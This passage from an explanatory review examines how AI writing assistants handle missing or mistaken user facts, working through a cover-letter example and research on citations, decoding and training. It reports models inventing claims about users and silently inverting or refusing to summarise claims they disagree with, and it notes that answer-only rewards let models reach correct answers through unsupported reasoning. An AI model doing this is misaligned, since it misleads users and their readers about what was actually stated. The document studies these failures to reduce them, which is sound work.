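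When the goal was unclear or missing, the agents' completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When the context was unclear or missing, they used an average of 66,600 more tokens without succeeding more often. When the constraints were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. For all three kinds of information, leaving it out reduced overall success more than making it ambiguous.

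Two features of the scoring exaggerate these effects. Nobody replied when an agent asked a question, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about the goal could count as failing to finish. The researchers also scored agents against the original constraints even in versions that omitted them, so part of the 73-point drop comes from agents breaking rules they hadn't been given.

Still, users do leave out constraints. The bakery applicant may not have told their manager about the job search, and may not think to mention this to the assistant. A letter that offers the manager as a referee would look complete to both the assistant and a quick reader.

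Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. They replaced the result of every run in which an agent asked something with the average result that the same model and harness achieved on that task with full instructions. This assumes that the agent got a complete answer and used it well. Even under that generous assumption, asking would mainly have helped agents finish incomplete work, and most constraint violations would have remained, probably because an agent has little reason to ask about a restriction it doesn't know exists. For a letter, it may therefore help to routinely ask a question such as whether there is anything the employer shouldn't learn, even when the request seems complete.

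How often assistants asked questions varied more between harnesses (the software around the model) than between models. A developer who wants an assistant to ask more often may therefore have more success changing the harness than switching models.

### How many questions to ask

Asking even one question can help. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) used 518 search queries based on real ones from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Each query had a full version and a vague version with details removed. A model saw the vague version and could ask one, two or three questions, which a simulated user answered using only the full version. Every model got better search results with one question than with none, and two or three questions brought further gains. But the researchers had chosen queries that most needed clarification, so the benefit for a typical query is probably smaller.

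Asking more questions doesn't always help. In software engineering tasks with incomplete instructions, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because the answers added irrelevant material to the model's input. The researchers trained a model to prefer questions relevant to the task that a user could answer. It matched GPT-5's performance (36.80%) while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

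Both experiments used simulated users, who don't get annoyed or give up, so the results show what questions can add but provide little evidence about q, the burden on the person answering. For a cover letter, asking two or three questions in a single message seems a sensible starting point, with placeholders for any information still missing.

### Letting users make the choices

An assistant can also get missing information through the product's design. Replying to an email involves small decisions, such as whether to accept an invitation or agree to a deadline. If the assistant drafts the whole reply at once, it has to guess them all.

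Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*, built a phone app in which users tap the sentences in an incoming email that they want to answer. Under each tapped sentence, a box opens where they can type a reply or a few keywords. The AI then suggests sentences, which the designers intended to include positive, neutral and negative replies. Users can combine the pieces themselves or have the AI turn them into a full email, with its changes highlighted.

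A study with 126 people compared this design with typing by hand and with generating a complete reply. Participants used the AI to varying degrees and still typed less and made fewer errors. Their emails also varied more in content than fully generated ones, though that isn't evidence of accuracy. The design does remove one source of unsupported commitments, because the user can decide about the invitation before the model writes about it.

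Another approach is to let people specify in advance when they want help, although they may not predict this well. Lai and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of imaginary email situations and asked in which one they would rather have an AI draft. Across 750 comparisons, the effort of composing the email was the best predictor of their choices (a correlation of 0.597), while urgency had almost no predictive power. Yet when participants ranked the factors afterwards, they put urgency first.

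Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so participants rated the two about equally important. A system that weighted the factors by the stated rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 61.3% for one that used people's actual choices and 58.9% for one that weighted every factor equally. The study was about when to offer a draft, not when to ask a question, but it still gives developers a reason to check a setting such as "only ask me about important things" against what users do when questions appear.

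### What developers require of their models

Under developers' published rules, a model should generally ask the user or disclose its guess rather than guess silently, but much is left to its judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed misunderstanding the task as a risk and gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the model was supposed to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

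The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives intent a larger role. Newsroom America quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), an article in the German trade press, reports that the model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

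Looking for the intent behind a request could become an excuse for guessing. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email. It should not "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision" that the user has already made. Similarly, an assistant writing the bakery letter may expect the applicant to accept evening work if the employer insists, but it can't write that they are willing.

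Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. The bank details example seems open to that criticism, since almost anyone would want the agent to check. It is harder to decide how much an assistant may infer from "helped prepare the annual audit". The rules also describe intended behaviour, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

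Anthropic puts more weight on character. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models and is used directly in training them. In announcing it, Anthropic wrote of "the high standards of honesty we want Claude to hold" and of wanting the model to show judgement and sensitivity in real decisions. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Good judgement might handle the audit better than any rule could, but rules are easier to test, because a reviewer can check whether a model disclosed an assumption more easily than whether it judged wisely.

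### When the user's own statement is false

When a user gets their own facts wrong, a faithful draft passes the error on to the reader, and the assistant usually has no way to know.

Sometimes, though, the information the user supplied contains evidence of the error. The applicant might give a start date that doesn't fit their "two years" at the bakery, or might say they are studying for a certificate and later ask for the phrase "certified accountant". *When and What to Ask* (2026) warns that a model that accepts users' mistaken statements uncritically may amplify the misunderstanding. The assistant should point out the conflict and ask which version is right, rather than assume the earlier one is, because the applicant may have since passed the final exam.

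If the applicant confirms they have no certificate but still wants the phrase, asking again won't help. The assistant should decline to write it, explain why, and offer the strongest accurate alternative, such as "currently studying for an accounting certificate". By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI wants its models to warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. That deference is easiest to defend when the user bears the consequences, but here the employer bears many of them, and OpenAI's principle of minimising harm covers the foreseeable effects of what a model does.

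An assistant that treated every generous self-description as a lie would be insulting and often wrong. "Proficient" is a matter of opinion, unlike "certified", which is a matter of record. If the assistant reminds the applicant that they described their QuickBooks skills as basic, and they reply that they have improved since, it should write "proficient", because they know their skills better than it does.

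## Supplying the user's facts and linking each sentence to them

A model that has all the facts can still exaggerate them or leave them out when it writes. One safeguard is to turn what the user said into a numbered list and have the model cite an entry for every claim it makes about the user. A reviewer can then easily spot claims without a citation, and check each of the others against one entry instead of the whole conversation.

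### The procedure

1. Gather the supplied information, without the assistant's own drafts and suggestions.
2. Break this material into short numbered facts, keeping the user's wording and every qualifier.
3. Retrieve the facts that are relevant to the request.
4. Plan the text by assigning facts to paragraphs.
5. Write it, giving each claim about the user a pointer to the fact or facts behind it.
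6. Remove any claim that has no pointer, or mark the gap for the user. Correct any claim that goes further than its fact.

The bakery applicant's eight facts fit into seven entries:

- F1: works part-time as a bookkeeper at a bakery
- F2: has worked there for two years
- F3: knows basic QuickBooks
- F4: helped prepare the annual audit
- F5: is studying for an accounting certificate
- F6: can start in March
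- F7: wants day shifts

"Part-time" could have its own entry, but then the model might pick up the job and leave the limit behind.

Now suppose the model drafts two sentences:

> I have worked part-time as a bookkeeper at a bakery for two years (F1, F2), and I helped prepare the annual audit (F4). I am a certified accountant (F5) and have also run payroll.

The first sentence matches its entries, including "part-time" and "helped". In the second, the payroll claim has no pointer because the list has no entry about payroll, so the assistant should delete the claim or leave a placeholder. The error in "certified accountant" is harder to catch because the phrase points to a real entry, and software that looked only for missing pointers would accept it. F5 records only that the applicant is studying, so the corrected sentence is "I am studying for an accounting certificate (F5)." The software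 can then hide the labels in the finished letter and show the relevant fact when the applicant selects a phrase.

A sentence like "Thank you for considering my application" needs no pointer, because it makes no claim that anyone would check. "I have long admired your company" does need one, because it makes a claim about the applicant that the applicant never stated.

A model can read seven facts at once, so this letter doesn't need the retrieval step. A user with years of old résumés and messages may need it, but a search can miss relevant material. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval with 222 medical questions, each written from one section of a clinical guideline. A keyword search that returned five sections included the right one for 72.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5, choosing from short summaries of the sections, found it for 93.2% while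 returning about four sections. If all the user's material fits in the model's input, skipping the search avoids these misses.

But a model may also neglect part of what it is given. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) gave two small models five documents for each biomedical question, and 81.8% of the citations went to the first two. Larger models may draw on the documents more evenly. Still, the planning step is an easy precaution, because a plan that assigns no paragraph to F7 shows that the letter is about to omit the day shifts.

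### Citation features and quote-first prompting

Developers can build these pointers themselves or use a ready-made citation feature. Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes one such feature, which splits a document into sentences or accepts blocks that the developer has already separated. Separate blocks suit a fact list because each fact can be its own block for the model to cite. The model's answer comes back in pieces, and each piece can include pointers to the passages that support it.

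The software copies the cited words from the document, so the model doesn't have to retype them. For this reason, a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed that every citation would contain a valid pointer to the supplied documents, but not that every claim would have a citation. When a developer uses the feature to extract particular details, such as a start date, Anthropic advises checking that each has a value and at least one citation, because either could be missing. The model also reads a document's title and an optional note about its context but can't cite them, so a fact that a developer puts in that note could reach the letter without a citation.

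Quote-first prompting, which needs no special feature, has the model copy out the relevant passages word for word and number them, then write using only those passages. If it finds none, it reports that. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends this method for documents of more than about 20,000 tokens. It also describes the reverse order, in which the model drafts first, then looks for a quote to support each claim, deletes the claims that have none and leaves empty brackets in their place.

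The quotes need to be long enough to keep their qualifiers. A quote cut to "prepare the annual audit" would seem to support a claim that the applicant prepared it alone. The prompts in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system that answers research questions with extracts from papers, require complete sentences copied verbatim, or an empty list when a document contains nothing relevant.

Models don't always copy quotes accurately. Yeginbergen and colleagues tried replacing inexact quotes with the closest matching passage from the cited document, but this didn't always help. On one set of general-knowledge questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's score for citing the right passage from 12.8 to 61.9 out of 100. On the biomedical questions, the score of the other model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 28.8 to 20.9.

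### What a citation proves

A valid citation proves only that the cited passage exists in the source. The passage may not support the claim, and it may not be true.

*VeriTrail* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported claims, usefully requires that a careful reader of the excerpts would naturally infer the whole claim without making assumptions or using outside information. In its example, which resembles the language of cover letters, the fact that John worked on several team projects doesn't justify writing that he "highlights the importance of collaboration in driving innovation".

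A citation may support a sentence only partly or not at all. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), an entry in a contest on checking citations, uses four labels: supported, overstated, topical match and irrelevant. "I led the annual audit" linked to F4 would be overstated, because the wording in F4 is "helped prepare". "I have run payroll" linked to F1 would be a topical match, because F1 is about bookkeeping, which is related to payroll but isn't evidence that the user has run it.

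### How often citations support their claims

Zhang and colleagues measured how often models quote a source without giving enough evidence for the claim. Fourteen models answered the 222 medical questions from the retrieved guideline sections and were told to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. Software checked the wording of the quotes, and a judge model decided whether they supported the whole claim.

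| Model | Claims with a word-for-word quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The low figure for Claude Opus 5 is mostly due to incomplete quotes. In one answer, it wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quote covered only the aspirin and its purpose, not when to start it. When the judge model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found the missing evidence for most such claims, though a reader couldn't have confirmed them from the quotes alone. Claude Opus 5 much less often made a claim stronger than its source, such as by changing "should" to "must".

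Shorter sentences were easier to support. Quotes fully supported 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's claims of under 25 words, but only 28.1% of those of 35 or more. GPT-5.4 did better at every length, so sentence length doesn't explain all of the difference between the two models. Most models also improved when Zhang and colleagues told them explicitly that the quotes must support every point. For a letter, this suggests putting only one or two facts in each sentence and requiring a pointer for each fact. However, the researchers had chosen questions that the guidelines could answer, whereas a cover letter often needs facts the user never gave.

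Citations from web search distort their sources more seriously. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked 761,495 citations by ten models with search access and found that 30.6% distorted a real page. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. Their five-level scale includes intermediate faults such as a dropped qualifier, but most citations were either fully supported or attached to content that the page didn't contain. The medical test required a quote for every claim, which may have kept the models closer to their sources. Seo and colleagues gave no instructions about citation, so their results are better evidence of how search assistants cite by default than of how an assistant cites when working from a fact list.

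Rates like these also depend on who or what checks the citations. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The strictest checker had recognised only a quarter of the claims that people had labelled supported, so many of its objections were probably false alarms. When three of the checkers examined the same 300 sentences, 60% to 80% of the citations rejected by one were accepted by another. A product team that reports a rate of unsupported citations therefore needs to say which checker it used.

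### Repairing a bad pointer

Goo and colleagues propose a repair procedure that keeps the user's sentence intact where possible. If the checker rejects a citation, the software looks for another supplied passage that supports the claim and cites that one. If it finds none, it flags the sentence for a person to review instead of deleting it. In the bakery letter, if a correct sentence about the certificate cited F4 by mistake, the software would change the citation to F5. It would flag the payroll claim. In the answers Goo and colleagues examined, most claims that deserved a flag had no better passage available.

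The checker must approve the new passage before the software moves the pointer. A keyword search ranked the right passage first for 69% of test questions, but keyword searches can't distinguish support from contradiction, because contradictory sentences such as "I have run payroll" and "I have never run payroll" can share almost all their words.

The procedure also needs a rule for when to flag. The checker gives each citation a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim, and the software flags scores at or below a threshold τ. To choose τ, developers collect *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest. If they are willing to miss a share α of unsupported citations, they set τ to the score in position

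k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, k is 90. A new unsupported citation of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the 90th and getting a flag.

That guarantee holds only for citations of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues first set it using passages from elsewhere in the same paper, which were easy to reject. The threshold was supposed to catch 90% of unsupported citations, but it caught only 37% in a harder set, where the passage was often on topic but didn't support the claim. Telling "helped prepare" from "led" is hard in the same way. The developer of a letter-writing assistant would have to set the threshold with examples like this, and would probably have to review more sentences as a result.

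### A memoir written without the subject's records

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) reports the longest test of AI writing about a real person's life. In 2025, Renze used several OpenAI models to draft a gift book about her own life, with 366 first-person entries averaging 543 words. The documented inputs were a template, two sample entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. They didn't include her memoirs, talks or other records.

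In July 2026 an AI auditor compared the central scene of every entry with those records.

| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real person or setting, but an invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records anchors the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The records show that something in it is false | 19 | 5.2% |

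In total, 354 entries (96.7%) failed verification. The contradicted entries mentioned children she doesn't have and ocean crossings she never made. Most of the verified scenes came from her public career, such as when she joined the software company Evernote as its eighth employee. The entries in the large "weak" group resemble the errors in the bakery letter, because the models placed invented events among real employers and places.

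Renze then had newer models rewrite a random sample of 60 entries. In one version, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records and an instruction to use only corroborated material and indicate when it lacked information.

| Version of the 60 entries | Excerpts from her records | Verified | Failed verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 | No | 1 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 0 | 100% |
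| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 10 | 83.3% |

The improvement from 0 to 10 verified scenes is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013), but the experiment can't separate the effect of the excerpts from that of the instruction. The remaining 83.3% (95% interval 72.0% to 90.7%) is some evidence that supplying a person's records does little good, but the details of the test make that evidence considerably weaker than it looks.

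GPT-5.4 never saw the full records. The software took up to six keywords from the day's quotation, searched the records for lines containing them and gave the model the six best excerpts, each three lines long. For a quotation about courage, the search would have returned lines containing the word "courage", whether or not they told a usable story. The template asked for a personal anecdote anyway. Raters had to mark an entry "unverified" if it asserted nothing checkable, so a model that declined to invent a scene would have failed. The raters also worked from short excerpts found by keyword, so they may have missed confirmation elsewhere in the records. The result shows the limits of combining a crude search with a demand for a story every day, and a complete fact list might do much better.

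One limit of the original audit is that Renze is both the study's author and its subject. She ruled on only four critical items herself, and a language model assigned the other verdicts. Two more AI raters, which could make the same mistakes as the first model, each checked 60 of the entries. They agreed with the audit on whether a scene was verified in 95.0% and 98.3% of cases, but on the exact category in only 63.3% and 81.7%, largely because the instructions didn't define what counts as a real setting.

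Something marked "unverified" may still be true, since nobody keeps a record of everything that happens to them. The records disproved something in only 5.2% of the entries. The audit is also closer to a test of factuality than of faithfulness. The original models never received the records the auditor used, so a "verified" scene might have been a lucky guess.

### Keeping generated text out of the user's history

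Even when an assistant has good records, it needs somewhere to put the text it makes up to fill gaps. Abhinav (2026), in *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking*, describes a system called Resume Tailor that keeps such text apart from the candidate's history. It stores old résumés and career records in a "career vault" and searches them for experience relevant to a job advertisement. Each passage it finds gets a score:

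confidence = 0.6 × similarity of meaning + 0.4 × overlap of wording.

By default, the system discards passages that score below 0.75. A passage with 0.8 for meaning and 0.6 for wording scores 0.72, so the system discards it.

If the vault contains too little, a language model writes suggestions and is told not to invent employers, roles or performance figures. As a last resort, the system fills in templates based on the advertisement. It never places either kind of text under a named employer, and it leaves both out of the finished résumé, though the candidate can inspect them separately. A generated line about payroll could therefore never appear as something the bakery applicant did at the bakery. This is a good design for other writing assistants to copy because the protection doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction.

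The vault could undermine this because it also keeps generated résumé text from earlier sessions for reuse, and the system treats text from the vault as eligible for employer entries. If a review misses an invented line, the system could later reuse it as if it were part of the candidate's history. The system labels passages with the collection they came from, so a developer could prevent this by barring the collection of generated text from employer entries.

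Abhinav tested the vault on nine job advertisements, using one candidate's history of about fifteen years. The system's own score for how well a résumé fits a job rose by an average of 7.8 points for the six jobs that matched the candidate's past roles. One of these jobs gained 23 points, after the vault found old experience with data dashboards that the current résumé left out. The other five gained an average of 4.8. For two jobs in genomics and neuroscience, where the candidate had no background, the score fell by an average of 8.0 points because the search returned only superficially similar passages. The ninth job, a partial match, gained 2 points. Abhinav suggests that the system should retrieve nothing when the evidence is weak.

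The fit score measures how well a résumé matches a job advertisement, so a false claim could raise it. Abhinav saw no invented company names in 18 runs, but he did not measure whether the recorded sources were correct or whether they supported the finished text. The study covered one candidate and nine jobs, so it is better evidence that the design can be built than that it keeps résumés accurate.

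## Training and decoding methods that keep a model to the supplied text

Fact lists and citations make unsupported claims easier to find, but the model may still tend to write them. Developers can weaken that tendency by training the model differently or by changing decoding, the step where software picks each token from the model's scores.

### Why models depart from the text in front of them

When a prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training, both influence the next word. Suppose the bakery applicant adds that they have been studying for their certificate for three months. If people in the training text usually count their accounting studies in years, the model may favor "years" even though the applicant wrote "months".

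Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, sort these situations by whether the supplied text or the model's expectation is right. In "correction", the text is right and the expectation is wrong. In "resistance", the text is wrong and the model would have done better without it. In "agreement", both are right. A conflict over a fact about the user is nearly always a case of correction.

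Training for other goals can also make a model less faithful to its source. The later stage of training, which researchers suspected of making rewrites less accurate to the original, also teaches models to avoid harm. An October 2026 study compared models at successive points in that stage for a related problem, misreporting claims they disagree with.

### Silent changes and alignment training

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template, which presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. One made a claim that models tend to believe, and the other made a conflicting claim. The topics included health, social bias, mathematics and politics. Models had to summarise each document in one sentence, and a judge model decided whether the summary reported the claim unchanged. A summary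 could still pass if it added a separate note that the claim might be wrong. The main measure was

faithfulness gap = % faithful when the model agrees − % faithful when it disagrees.

The researchers tested 22 model versions from eight families, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The rest were downloadable models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Every version had a gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, and faithfully reported only 66.7% of the claims it disagreed with. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. In the Llama 3.1 family, for example, the gap was 7.2 points for the version with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 for the one with 70 billion.

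The study uses "silent override" for a fault in the model's written reasoning. When asked to think step by step before summarising, the model discusses the document's structure or style, then changes the claim without mentioning it. This was GPT-4o's most common reasoning fault. Claude Sonnet more often argued that the document was misinformation and used that as a reason not to report it as written. A related term, "silent inversion", describes a summary that changes the claim without telling the reader. If a document reports that a study confirmed 2 + 2 = 5, a silent inversion would report that the study confirmed 2 + 2 = 4.

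Models with similar gaps could behave very differently. On safety-related documents they disagreed with, one version of Tülu 3 70B silently inverted 46.9% of the claims. Claude Sonnet silently inverted 1.3% and refused to summarise 46.6%, an unhelpful response but one the user can at least see.

The problem also occurred outside summaries, when models answered a question about the document, judged whether it supported a claim, or copied out its main conclusion. Claude Sonnet's gap in the copying task was 45.4 points, the largest in the study. Seven models also summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, and were unfaithful to 37.2% to 45.7% of them when asked directly. But they usually softened the claim, and silently inverted it in only 2 of 4,592 responses. The high inversion rates may therefore depend on the authoritative style of the invented documents.

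Two kinds of evidence connect the gap to alignment training. The first is that the gap grows between training stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better.

| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |
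| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |

The second is a set of experiments in which Zahraei and colleagues changed the training data. Removing safety examples from both training stages made an 8B model 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics, but the overall gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Safety training therefore seems to explain some of the unfaithfulness on safety topics and little of the rest. Changing the preference labels had a larger effect. When the researchers labelled faithful summaries of disagreeable documents as the better answers and repeated DPO, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

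The model that scored answers for Tülu 3's training rated the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics, but in only 78.6% on safety topics, where the models were least faithful. Because it usually rated faithful answers higher on both, it would be too simple to conclude that preference training rewards unfaithful ones. The researchers also point out that another training method might have produced the same gap from the same data.

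Telling models to report only what the document stated, without adding their own judgement, helped most of the fifteen models but made five worse. Without this instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate warning. The instruction ruled out the warning, and the model became less faithful. An assistant writing for a user may do better if told to keep the user's claim in the draft and raise any doubts in the chat.

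Developers can also adjust a model's internal activity while it is running, a technique called steering. In Gemma 3 27B, researchers found a pattern of activity that distinguished documents the model disagreed with. Adjusting that pattern raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% in a small test. Steering can also keep a user's history out of answers to factual questions.

These results probably matter little for most of the bakery letter. The gap was close to zero on subjective topics, where models had no confident belief, and a model has no firm belief about when this applicant can start work. The risk is greater when a user's account conflicts with general knowledge. Someone might ask for a message telling their doctor that a medicine causes a symptom that isn't a known side effect. If the assistant changes this to "I am worried that the medicine might cause" the symptom, the doctor gets a weaker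 report than the patient gave.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding strengthens the influence of the supplied text without retraining the model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced it for models such as OPT and LLaMA. The software scores each possible next token twice, once with the supplied text in the prompt and once without it, and combines the results:

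adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context.

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment. At a = 0, the software uses the ordinary scores. Higher values favour tokens that the supplied text made more likely and penalise tokens that the model would have chosen without it.

In the example of the applicant's studies, let a = 0.5 and suppose that only two words are possible after "three":

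| Word | Score with context | Score without context | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| months | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 3.0 |
| years | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.25 |

With two options, the word whose score is higher by d has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d). The lead for "months" grows from 0.5 to 1.75, so its probability rises from 62% to 85%.

Here "months" already had the higher score, so a model that always picked the most likely word would have chosen it without the adjustment. The method matters more when the supplied text has narrowed the wrong word's lead but not eliminated it. If the scores with context were 1.5 for "months" and 2.0 for "years", ordinary decoding would favour "years". The adjusted scores would be 2.25 for "months" and 2.0 for "years", so the method would favour "months".

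Shi and colleagues reported that the method improved LLaMA's scores on measures of factuality in summaries by 14.3%. They found it especially effective when the supplied text contradicted what the model had learned.

The main drawback is that the model has to run twice for every token. The developer also needs the model's scores for all candidate tokens, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

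Jiang and colleagues prove that if the supplied text is wrong and the model would have been right without it, the adjustment makes the error more likely, with no upper limit as *a* grows. The adjustment can also make a text end too early or run on, because the end of a text is itself a token, and the adjustment exaggerates even a slight change that the context makes to its probability.

Cover letters are also difficult because the prompt may include a job advertisement as well as the applicant's facts. If the advertisement asks for a certified accountant and the software removes the whole prompt for the second calculation, the method will probably favour "certified" too. A developer could avoid this by keeping the advertisement in both calculations and removing only the applicant's facts from the second. Even then, the method only favours words that the facts make more likely, and doesn't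 check whether the finished sentence is true of the applicant.

Newer methods vary the strength of the adjustment instead of fixing it. AdaCAD bases it on how much the two sets of probabilities differ, so it changes little when they agree. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a method that predicts conflicts for whole sentences and adjusts more strongly for more severe ones.

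Jiang and colleagues go further by letting the model's own knowledge outweigh the supplied text. Their method compares the highest probability the model gives any token when it has the text with the highest it gives without it. If the probability is higher with the text, the method strengthens the text's influence. Otherwise, it blends the model's probabilities with and without the text. In tests where the supplied text was wrong and the model could answer correctly without it, earlier methods preserved the right answer less than 6% of the time, compared with 16% to 33% for the new one.

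That improvement could be a disadvantage for personal facts. In the "months" example, the model's most likely word has a probability of 62% with the context and 88% without it, when that word is "years". The new method would therefore blend in the model's prediction without the context and make "months" less likely than ordinary decoding does. Some of a search assistant's sources may well be unreliable, but for a letter based on the applicant's own facts, the older assumption that the context is right works better.

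### Rewarding supported sentences

Reinforcement learning changes the model during training, so it needs no second calculation when a user asks for a letter. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or judge model gives each a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the two that earned 1 become more likely and the other two less likely. The studies below all use a version of this method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

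Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning less faithful to the supplied text, even as its answers become more accurate. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model to answer questions from supplied passages while writing out their reasoning. When only correct answers earned a reward, the 1.7B model's accuracy score rose from 17.7 to 39.1 on questions about Wikipedia passages and from 50.7 to 53.5 on logic questions from exams. But its faithfulness score, based on how many reasoning steps the passages supported, fell from 67.7 to 63.6. The drop was similar when a second model did the judging.

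| Model | Faithfulness before training | Reward for correct answers only | Reward for correct answers and supported steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it less faithful to the supplied text, because it may reach the right answer through an unsupported step and still receive the full reward. In the test set that Pham and colleagues built, 49.5% of the responses with at least one unsupported step ended in the correct answer. They chose responses that were hard to judge, so the rate may differ in ordinary use. Rewarding supported steps as well improved both accuracy and faithfulness at every model size tested, though faithfulness improved much less in the larger models.

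Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, developed a more detailed version of step-level rewards, called FaithRL:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A small checking model gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not.
3. At an unsupported sentence, the software cuts the text off and has the model continue again from the supported part.
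4. If the final answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets −1. If the answer is right, each sentence keeps its own mark, less any penalty for repetition.

When the new version continues from the same opening as the original, the model learns to avoid the bad ending without learning to avoid the good sentences before it. If the original version receives reward R and the new version receives R′, the shared opening effectively receives their average, (R + R′)/2. The old ending receives −(R′ − R)/2 and the new one receives +(R′ − R)/2. With R = −1 and R′ = 1, the opening receives 0, the old ending −1 and the new ending +1.

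FaithRL raised average answer faithfulness from 66.2% to 79.8% for a 1.5B DeepSeek model. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-0.6B (81.3% to 83.5%) and Qwen3-1.7B (90.1% to 91.5%), which started higher. Rewarding only correct answers cut Qwen3-1.7B's faithfulness to 81.8%, in line with the GRACE result. The same reward raised the DeepSeek model's answer faithfulness to 77.3%, although its reasoning became less faithful, so a decline in the reasoning may not show in the final answer.

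Sentence-level rewards seem well suited to letters, where the employer will read every sentence. But they also encourage the model to write safe, empty sentences. Nie and colleagues had to penalise sentences that closely repeated earlier ones, because models were earning rewards for correct statements that added nothing. A letter made up of polite stock phrases would also contain no unsupported claims, so training for this task would need to reward the model for including the applicant's relevant facts as well.

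### Balancing answers and abstentions

Rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no incentive to say that the facts are missing, because a guess might be rewarded and "I don't know" never is. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests this as one reason models answer too readily.

In the PFaithBench benchmark, a model gets each question twice, once with a passage that contains the evidence needed to answer and once with a version that lacks a key piece of it. The model should answer correctly in the first case and abstain in the second. Because the question stays the same, a model can't do well just by recognising which questions look hard.

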